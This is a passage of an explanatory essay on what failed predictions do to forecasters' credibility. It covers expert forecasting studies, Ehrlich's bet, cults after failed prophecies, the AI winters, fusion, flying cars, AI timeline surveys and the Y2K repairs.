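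UCLA Anderson Review describes two later tournaments in which social and behavioural scientists made monthly forecasts for a year. On average, they were no more accurate than the general public.

Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked what they now thought. Few had changed their minds as much as their own earlier statements implied they should. He listed the defences they used, and some recur in almost any argument about a failed prediction:

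- They had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded.
- Only the timing was off, and the event was still on its way.
- An outside shock that nobody could have foreseen had upset a sound forecast.
- They had made the right mistake, because overestimating the danger was safer than underestimating it.

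Any of these defences can be true. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995, so an expert who had predicted its secession was not being unreasonable. But the defences look self-serving because experts used them selectively. A forecaster who blames luck for her failures should also be willing to credit it for her successes, yet experts whose forecasts had come true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

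### Paul Ehrlich

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that mass starvation would occur in the 1970s, is well known for repeatedly forecasting disaster. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals, and ten years later the price of all five, adjusted for inflation, had fallen. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

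Paul Ehrlich kept his scientific standing despite his failed predictions. In 1990, the year he lost his bet with the economist Julian Simon, he won a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The Crafoord judges rewarded his research on animal populations, which his predictions about famine had not discredited. His reputation suffered among economists and conservative commentators, who have cited the bet against environmental warnings ever since.

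*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an essay on forecasting, concludes that Ehrlich and Simon both became more dogmatic as they gathered more information for their own side. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on *The Population Bomb* with him, wrote that the book's most serious flaw was being too optimistic. In 2015 he told the documentary makers Retro Report that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an ordinary person. This timing defence is weak here because the book gave the decade in which hundreds of millions would starve, so the decade was part of its claim.

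Simon's win is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than Simon's admirers suppose. Economists who later checked other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not, so Simon was right about the 1980s but also partly lucky. Ehrlich's failed famine forecast counts against him much more heavily than losing the bet on metal prices does.

### When being right is a bad sign

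Someone who correctly predicts a crash that everyone else missed usually gains great standing. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

Judging forecasters by a single crash can favor the less accurate one. In an invented example, five crashes occur in a hundred months. A cautious forecaster predicts a crash four times and is right twice. An excitable one predicts a crash forty times and is right four times. The excitable forecaster is twice as likely to have predicted any given crash, so someone who judges the two by that crash alone will probably choose the excitable one. Counting both false alarms and missed crashes, the excitable forecaster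 made 37 mistakes over the hundred months, compared with 5 for the cautious one.

According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang said that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and warned against giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks". In a 2013 Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell says that one lucky year also gives a firm an advantage in the next. An entrepreneur's second success may owe more to the money from the first than to foresight.

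However, a worse forecaster can be more useful as a source of warnings. Suppose that protecting oneself against a crash costs one unit and prevents a loss of 20. Over the hundred months, someone who heeded the excitable forecaster would pay for protection 40 times and avoid four crashes, leaving her 40 units better off, compared with 36 for someone who heeded the cautious forecaster. If protection were more expensive, the cautious forecaster would easily be the more useful one. So Denrell and Fang's result is a good reason not to treat one spectacular hit as proof of insight, but not a reason to ignore everyone who warns often.

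### Forecasts of climate catastrophe

Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the predicted dates of 48 had passed, and none of those forecasts had come true. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. In the eleven forecasts made before 2000, the catastrophe was 22 years away on average, compared with 21 years in the 68 later ones.

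Predicted dates have stayed about twenty years away on average, but an average over many different people cannot show that individual forecasters moved their deadlines each time one passed, though some did. People who want the public to act tend to choose a date close enough to matter and far enough off to allow time to act, so forecasters who had never heard of each other might well settle on similar horizons.

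Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, so people searching the web are more likely to find a confident forecast from a non-scientist than a cautious one from a scientist. The researchers suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. This is consistent with forecasts competing for attention, although some of the non-scientists were celebrities who would have had wide coverage however they phrased their forecasts.

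A passed deadline also doesn't always show that a forecast was wrong. Apart from Ehrlich, the researchers single out Prince Charles, now King Charles III, for repeatedly setting new deadlines. In 2009 he said that the world had 96 months to avert "irretrievable" climate and ecosystem collapse. That period ended in 2017 with no collapse, but he had said that collapse would be unavoidable by then, not that it would have happened. His 2019 statement that the next 18 months would be decisive does count against him, because it was already too late if his first deadline was right.

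The pair argue that repeated failed forecasts undermine public trust in the science behind them, and that scientists who try to look unanimous may make the danger seem more serious but themselves less believable. Both ideas are plausible, but their study counted forecasts and did not measure trust.

The central forecasts of climate science have done well, so anyone who has lost trust in the whole field because of failed predictions has misjudged it. In a 2020 study, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others had assumed the wrong levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which depend partly on what people choose to emit. After the researchers corrected for that, 14 of the 17 matched. This record supports the physics, but it is much weaker evidence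 for forecasts of famine, war or social collapse, which also depend on how societies respond to the warming.

Scientists sometimes punish colleagues for reckless forecasts. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) recalls that he and others criticised a 2008 claim of imminent global cooling, as well as predictions, based only on extending a curve, that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish. He doubts that scientists generally keep quiet about bad outcomes, and mentions a dramatic forecast of Arctic ozone loss that he and colleagues made in 2005, which turned out well. A commenter signing as "stefan" disagrees, writing that scientists who stick their necks out risk ridicule from colleagues and a loss of credibility, and that it is much safer to stay in the moderate mainstream.

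He complains of almost exactly what Ottaviani and Sørensen's model would predict. If he is right, public figures lose too little standing when they are wrong, while scientists fear losing so much that some may understate real dangers. One comment and one blogger's impressions are not enough to show how common this is.

### What followers do after a miss

The standard reference on how followers respond to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told a small group that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. According to the book, the failed prophecy made the core members more committed, and people who had avoided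 publicity began to seek converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A believer who had given up her job for the prophecy could ease the discomfort by persuading others that she had been right.

For decades, people cited *When Prophecy Fails* as proof that failed prophets keep their followers. In 2025 Thomas Kelly re-examined the book using newly unsealed archives and concluded that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed in December. Afterwards its leader, Dorothy Martin, recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers observing the group also interfered by inventing psychic messages. One of them, Henry Riecken, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax.

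Kelly's findings remove the most famous evidence that failure strengthens belief, but they do not show that followers always leave. Martin continued to claim contact with spiritual beings for decades under another name. In 1960 more than a hundred members of an American church spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported that the group kept its faith afterward but did not try to convert anyone.

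Readers of a book about the future have given up far less than people who left their jobs to wait for a flood, so they should find it easier to change their minds or forget. Poortinga and Pidgeon's experiment on genetically modified food, in which people with strong views interpreted bad news to fit those views, is a better guide to such readers than research on sects.

### When one forecaster's mistake hurts the rest

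Many forecasters believe that failed forecasts also damage trust in other forecasts. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who make or study forecasts in fields such as retail, public health and humanitarian aid for *Good intentions, unintended consequences*. One said that bad forecasts lead people to dismiss reliable ones, so that all forecasts "get tarred with the same brush". The interviewee recalled that Nigel Lawson, the former British finance minister, disparaged forecasting as a whole after oil price forecasts failed badly in 2014. Another said that as wrong forecasts accumulated during the COVID-19 pandemic, it became easy to say that forecasts were useless, though that was not a rational conclusion.

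These are the impressions of people whose own reputations are at stake, and the interviewers asked them specifically about the harm forecasts do. The study did not measure whether the public trusted one forecaster less because of another's mistake. Lawson may also have thought little of forecasters before 2014.

The interviews are better evidence about how forecasters behave when they fear such damage. One interviewee described pressure from employers who want a single confident number. A forecaster who honestly says the outcome is very uncertain may look incompetent and risk being sacked. A researcher who produced influenza forecasts said that public health staff let his team publish them only after the flu season, too late to be useful, because the staff feared criticism and a loss of public trust if the forecasts proved wrong.

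## What did broken promises about AI, fusion and flying cars do to those fields?

Many forecasters fear that one person's mistake will damage everyone else's credibility. AI research is a good place to look for such damage because its founders made bold public promises that failed, and funders twice withdrew much of their support.

### What the founders of AI promised

The table gives some of the early promises that Muehlhauser collected. The last column follows from what each man said at the time.

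| Year | Speaker | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will write music that critics find beautiful | 1967 |
| 1959 | I.J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Self-improving machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 |
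| 1963 | John McCarthy | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far cleverer than any human | 1984 to 2004 |

The McCarthy entry is weaker than the others, because it comes from a book that the roboticist Hans Moravec published 25 years later.

In 1962 Good thought the great change would come in about 1978, and in 1970 he thought it would come in about 1994. He always said that he was guessing, and in 1970 he allowed himself ten years either way, but no such machine had appeared by the end of 2004.

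These eminent men may not have been typical. Most early AI publications gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write down their doubts. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years. They were right, since no machine had reached that level by 2022, but funders had mostly heard from the optimists.

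### The Lighthill report

As applications for AI grants increased, Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading about the field and writing to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and robot-building that was supposed to connect the two. Lighthill thought the first two had produced respectable but disappointing results and the robots had done much worse. He doubted that AI was a coherent field.

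His main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten moves at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after five steps and ten billion after ten. Methods that worked for coloured blocks on a table therefore would not work in a real kitchen.

Lighthill also cited the field's failed predictions as a reason to doubt its new ones. Respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened since. He admitted that it might be fairer to judge the researchers by their achievements than by their hopes, but thought the comparison justified because some were still making wild claims.

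He was right about those dates and right that the general-purpose methods of the time would not scale up, but he was too gloomy about almost everything else. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach", that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that the prospects for commercially useful machine translation were poor. Computers now do all three routinely. The missed dates were a good guide to whether the next few would be met, but not to whether the technology would ever work.

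The overview with the online copy of the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as the basis for ending AI support at all but two universities. McCarthy complained in his review that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

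### Was there really a first winter?

Historians often date the first "AI winter", a period of lost funding and interest, to about 1973. American events fit that account less neatly than British ones. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after an expert committee reported in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text was not in sight. The military research agency DARPA cut its AI spending in the early 1970s, but Congress had also told it to concentrate on work with a military purpose, which would have hurt basic research even if the AI predictions had come true. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson later called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

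The disappointment may have harmed neural networks most. These are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early one to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple versions could not do certain things. The proofs applied only to those versions, but funders gave up on the others too, and money for the whole approach dwindled to almost nothing. This spillover probably delayed the development of today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks.

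### Expert systems

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules based on specialists' knowledge. One configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and Britain restored much of the support it had cut. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

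Researchers who remembered the 1960s worried that AI would disappoint people again. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that a fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment, "as happened before". At a 1984 panel Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, asked his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", a phrase that later became the name for the downturn that followed.

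The warning came true. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because people had to keep updating their rules, and they could make absurd mistakes on cases that no rule covered. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations had become as fast and far cheaper. DARPA cut its AI spending again around the same time, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

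Muehlhauser thinks this second boom was mainly about useful narrow products, and that few people were then promising human-level machines. If so, investors in the late 1980s lost money on overpriced business software. Their losses were very weak evidence about whether human-level machines were possible, but both the software and the hypothetical machines were called "AI".

### What researchers stopped saying

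After 1973, experts rarely discussed the possibility of human-level machines within a few decades. Researchers who later collected published forecasts of such machines found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Muehlhauser knows of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when such machines would arrive. Older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming.

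Some also avoided the term "artificial intelligence". When British funders returned to the subject in 1982, they called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists avoided the term for fear of being seen as dreamers. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put a person on the "lunatic fringe".

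The embarrassment around AI began before the AI winters. McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability". Researchers' silence about human-level machines also doesn't prove that they were afraid to discuss them. A researcher who had spent ten years failing to make a robot recognise a cup had good reason to think such machines were far away, and might have had nothing to say about them.

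The AI winters may well have made researchers slower to take long-run dangers seriously, because it is hard to discuss the dangers of a machine when colleagues think it naive even to mention the machine. No study seems to have measured this effect among researchers or the public, so the evidence is testimony. Muehlhauser reports meeting the view that, because AI has so often been overhyped, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well.

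In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax, arguing that people feared malevolent AI because they misunderstood how far away machines with their own intentions were. In a later essay on bad forecasts, he wrote that mistaken predictions make people afraid of things that are not going to happen. On this view, promoters and worriers make the same mistake about timing, so anyone who has learned to discount the promoters should also discount the worriers.

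*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, offers another explanation for why people dismiss warnings about AI. Someone whose job is testing software that finds edges in photographs will think of that software when they hear "AI", so a warning about AI will sound silly to them regardless of the field's history. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

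### Fusion power

Fusion power has missed more predicted dates than AI, and over a longer period. The usual joke is that it is thirty years away and always will be. Peter Turchi, a physicist with sixty years in the field, thinks the joke is too kind. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), he recalls that the reactor was expected to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and thirty years away when they were thirty years old.

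In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who is also chief strategist of a fusion company, describes how he tested the joke that fusion is always years away. His 2023 review covered 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated when fusion would arrive. He and two colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. Adding the estimated number of years to the year in which experts gave the estimate shows how the predicted date changed.

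| Year of estimate | Years until first fusion electricity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Takeda takes the last row as evidence of progress, and in one sense it is, because the predicted date has not changed for ten years. But between 1993 and 2013 it was pushed back by about 28 years, so the expected wait grew, which is worse than the joke implies. The figures are also rough, because the team did not search the literature systematically and counted a writer's repetition of somebody else's "thirty years" as the writer's own view.

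Experts still disagree about when fusion power will arrive. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), an explainer by a long-standing fusion researcher, rejects publicity suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive in the next ten to twenty years. Many private companies expect to generate power in the 2030s. These claims concern different milestones, since a first plant that feeds some electricity into the grid may come decades before one that makes money.

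Fusion has lost some public funding because it is behind schedule, though it is hard to say how much. The US Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996. By then oil was cheap and the urgency of the 1970s had gone, so the budget would have suffered even if fusion had been on schedule. Cuts in turn caused more delay. A US government plan from 1976 gave several levels of spending and a date for a working reactor at each, except the lowest, which would never produce one. Spending later fell below that lowest level. The dates depended on funding that fusion did not receive, but people who quote them usually leave out that condition.

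Fusion's missed dates do not seem to have deterred investors. Private fusion companies have raised more than $9 billion, according to a consultancy's analysis in Energy Jobline's *Is fusion finally within reach?* (2025). Takeda also polled the Japanese public and describes people there as sharing the experts' optimism. Nobody seems to have measured whether the missed dates lowered public trust in fusion scientists.

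### Flying cars

The flying car is a stranger case because engineers did build it. Henry Ford said in 1940 that a combined aeroplane and motorcar was coming, though people might smile at the idea. Waldo Waterman had already flown one in 1937. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which could tow its own folded wings, received American certification in 1956. Taylor found very few buyers and built about half a dozen.

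Engineers built working flying cars, but ordinary people never came to own them. A car needs to be heavy enough to grip the road and protect its passengers in a crash, while an aeroplane needs to be light, so a machine that does both jobs does both badly. The owner also needed a pilot's licence, somewhere to take off and reasonable weather. Designs that take off vertically don't need a runway, but they use much more energy and are very noisy. A rich enthusiast could accept these drawbacks, but a commuter would not.

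People who want to dismiss a forecast now ask where their flying car is. J. Storrs Hall's 2018 book *Where Is My Flying Car?* largely blames regulation for its absence. The investor Peter Thiel's firm made the complaint famous in 2011 with the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The firm was criticizing engineers and investors who had stopped trying, but people more often use the example to mock those who expect too much.

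The flying car is a poor reason to doubt forecasts in general, because people chose that example because it is funny. *The Jetsons*, the 1962 cartoon that most people have in mind, also showed video calls, flat screens and robot vacuum cleaners, which people rarely mention. The story was set in 2062, so the date for its flying cars has not passed.

The joke has not driven investors away from flying cars either. They have put billions of dollars into electric air taxis, and in 2023 Chinese regulators certified a pilotless two-seater to carry passengers, though these aircraft are closer to small helicopters than to cars. Brooks (2018), who rescores his dated predictions every year, expected that nobody would be able to just go out and buy a flying car before 2036, and thought it quite possible that nobody would by 2050.

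### Why fields keep overpromising

AI lost its funding for years and researchers stopped using the name, while fusion research continued and flying cars became a joke that investors ignore. Sociologists who study expectations have tried to explain such differences. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of research on how promises about the future affect what people do now. The basic idea is that, long before anyone can check a promise, it attracts attention and money, influences what researchers work on, and gives officials a reason to spend. Funders then turn the promise into milestones and deadlines that researchers have to meet.

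Sensible people overpromise because a field that describes its prospects modestly may lose its grant to one that doesn't. Winston said much the same about AI in 1982, recalling that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The harm comes later and affects everyone in the field, including those who were careful.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examined xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, through interviews with researchers and officials and discussion groups with the public. It reports that failed expectations in clinical biotechnology have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of professions and companies. The people interviewed also kept comparing xenotransplantation with other technologies, such as gene therapy. Comparisons like these might be how one technology's failure reduces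 trust in another, since people asked to believe in a new treatment remember the last one, even if only the tone of the announcements was similar.

Business consultants often draw this as a "hype cycle", in which expectations soar, crash, and then rise gradually as the technology matures. Hudson (2016), in *Dangerous(ly seductive) curves ahead*, quotes Borup and colleagues' objection that many technologies never reach the final rise. Some stop at disillusionment, and others go straight into another period of inflated hopes, as AI did around 1980. During a crash, people can't tell from the curve which outcome will follow.

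The fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it, is the best-measured case. Newspaper interest in fuel cells for heating and powering buildings peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cell technology. By comparison, it had run 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Interest then fell sharply as the products failed to appear, but research and development continued almost as before. People had lowered their hopes for the technology but still believed in the larger aims it served, such as clean energy and small local power plants. By then the field also had regular conferences and public programmes that did not depend on newspaper coverage.

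*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that organisations' reactions depended on how far they had built the technology into their strategy, how much they relied on outside approval, and their role in the industry.

Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after about ten years of hype, hydrogen researchers found it difficult to raise money, especially from private investors, and blamed their own overpromising. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a paper on the same episode, concludes that the damage was greatest where high hopes had not yet led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

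The damage seems to have depended partly on how each field was funded and organized. British AI in 1973 consisted mainly of a few university groups that relied on one research council, and a single hostile report was enough to bring most of it down. American AI had several funders and suffered less. Fusion had national laboratories and international treaties, which are hard to end over a reputation for missed predictions. This explanation comes from looking back at three histories, and it probably has exceptions.

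### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for past long-range forecasting exercises he could score, but learned little from them, partly because many forecasts were too vague to judge.

Shannon Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 that the technology forecasts they scored were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts with shorter horizons did better, as did those based on numerical trends. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when, as the history of chess computers would suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites an analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which trends and models also beat expert opinion. It adds that these methods are hard to apply to human-level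 AI, because its arrival depends on new ideas, which cannot be plotted as a trend, as well as on faster computers.

The best-known study of AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. It tested two old jokes about such predictions. The data did not support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, but the most common prediction did match the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The study also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

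Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data lacked any record of who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column recording how each person had reached their prediction, so Brooks, Good and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

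| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, which is unsurprising because someone who thought it was a century away would probably have chosen another subject. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies this as one of two likely biases towards early dates. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The paper suggests that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

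Brooks had already cited the mistaken finding in his 2014 essay, along with the clustering at 15 to 25 years, and concluded that no one knows when human-level AI will come and that people are just guessing. The clustering was real, so his conclusion had some basis. But if people are only guessing, human-level AI could come sooner than they expect as easily as later, and Brooks treated their ignorance only as a reason to relax. The World Economic Forum article, published a month later, was more even-handed, concluding that confident claims that human-level AI is very far away deserve as much doubt as confident claims that it is close.

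## Was the Y2K warning a false alarm, and what did people conclude from it?

Y2K was a warning, unlike the forecasts about AI, fusion and flying cars, which were promises. Engineers and economists still disagree about whether the work done in response prevented a disaster or wasted money. The evidence suggests that it partly did both.

### The fault and the forecasts

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the programmers expected companies to replace the programs long before the century ended. Many companies didn't. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65 instead of 35. Other programs would read 00 as 1900 and treat a new bill as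 a century overdue.

The fault was real, and some engineers noticed it early. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls working at a bank that was installing new accounting software in 1986. His manager pointed out that the software would start to fail in 1999, when it first handled deposits maturing in the new century. The bank refused to change its plans, the manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

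In the 1990s, concern spread from big accounting programs to the chips inside lifts, power stations and hospital equipment. Owners could not easily rewrite these chips, so a dangerous fault in them would have meant replacing a lot of machinery.

Predictions varied widely. In July 1998 Anderson, by then a computer scientist at Cambridge, told a university seminar that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than two days. He gave a 15% chance to smaller disruptions at home, 60% to indirect trouble from business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable damage. He thought these estimates were typical of engineers working on the problem.

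Officials were less precise. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The Canberra Times reports that the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that by the end of 1999, governments were saying that repairs had largely solved the problem and that they expected only minor disruption.

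Popular alarmists predicted the end of the world as we know it, and some looked forward to a simpler society afterwards. MacGregor's *Public response to Y2K* (2003) describes newspaper predictions that ranged from a day or two of banking problems to failures of electricity, telephones and food distribution. Whether the Y2K warning was a false alarm therefore depends on which warning is meant.

### What it cost and what broke

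The usual figure for Y2K spending in the United States is $100 billion, but the Senate committee also cited one consultancy's estimate of $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Estimators had no agreed way of counting, and some of the money went on new computers that organisations would have bought anyway.

The committee's closing report, from February 2000, lists faults in dozens of countries, though the committee could not verify each one. A bank's error caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments under Medicare, the American health programme for the elderly. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station. Some repairs also caused problems. In Manatee County, Florida, faulty fixes delayed correct utility bills for 20,000 customers by a month.

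Anderson had given this outcome a 20% chance. A sceptic who had given it 90% should gain credibility relative to him by a factor of 4.5, which is a real loss for Anderson but far from a ruinous one. Anderson had also changed his mind before the new year. Cambridge had examined the systems of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, and found no bugs that would have seriously affected its work even if everyone had ignored them until January. He published that result in December 1999, under the subtitle "Reasons not to Panic".

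### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

A simple calculation illustrates the preparedness paradox. Suppose someone in 1999 thought it equally likely that the danger was serious and that the experts had exaggerated it. If they had exaggerated, a quiet New Year was certain. If the danger was serious but the repairs were thorough, a quiet New Year was still likely, say 90%. A quiet New Year in the United States should therefore have raised her estimate of the chance that the experts had exaggerated only from 50% to about 53%. If the repairs had been perfect, it should not have changed her estimate at all. People who concluded from the quiet alone that the repairs were unnecessary were mistaken.

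A country that made few repairs, such as Italy, is a better test of whether the danger was exaggerated. If a serious danger would have left Italy only a 20% chance of escaping trouble, then its quiet New Year favours exaggeration over serious danger by five to one.

The economist John Quiggin thinks that most organisations should have repaired only their critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. His main evidence comes from countries thought to be poorly prepared. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most embassy staff from some countries. These warnings were false alarms.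 Quiggin adds that small firms everywhere did little and had few problems.

One reply from defenders of the repairs is that countries shared software. The Spectator describes how suppliers such as Microsoft and Novell issued corrections for their products, so an Italian firm that installed one benefited from work done elsewhere. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their systems abroad. These points are a good answer to the claim that nothing needed fixing, but a weaker defence of the expense of having every customer check every device. At Cambridge, suppliers had already provided corrections for all the major equipment that needed them.

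Another reply is that countries that started late could copy finished solutions. Quiggin answers that Australia should then have waited and copied too. That is a fair point about Australia, but somebody had to develop the tools first. The committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work the late starters did in the last two months of 1999. It also found that many countries had set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the permanent repair. If that was enough to get through January, many organisations elsewhere had paid for more than they urgently needed.

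The committee also reported the argument that other countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He also points out that old mainframes, where the fault was most common, should have caused the most trouble in less advanced countries. But less automated offices can return to paper more easily, and the committee says many places did run systems by hand.

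Finally, organisations may have fixed their failures quietly. "There were many people who were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems", Bennett told the Senate, according to Deseret News. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although news services had reported faults in many of them. The committee's list of failures includes some in Italy, at the Naples and Venice courthouses and at a court in Bari that accidentally erased its 1999 data. But this reply also supports Quiggin's argument, because if an organisation can repair a fault before the public notices, it could have waited until the fault occurred to fix it. More than 70% of American companies said in surveys before the New Year that they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard of almost none of them.

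Together, these replies might raise from 20% to 50% the chance that Italy would have had a quiet New Year even if the danger had been serious. A quiet New Year there would then be twice as likely if the danger was exaggerated as if it was serious, which still supports Quiggin but is far from conclusive.

The evidence about embedded chips is stronger. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. The worst predictions depended heavily on these chips failing, so they had lost most of their support before January 1, 2000.

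Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive even by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. His conclusion is slightly too strong, because even if the expected number of critical failures had been three in 1999, and so five or six in 2000, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 1999. The record was therefore consistent with a handful of serious failures in 2000, but not with the thousands that a general collapse would have required. This calculation also assumes that failures happen independently, whereas the alarmists feared that one would set off others.

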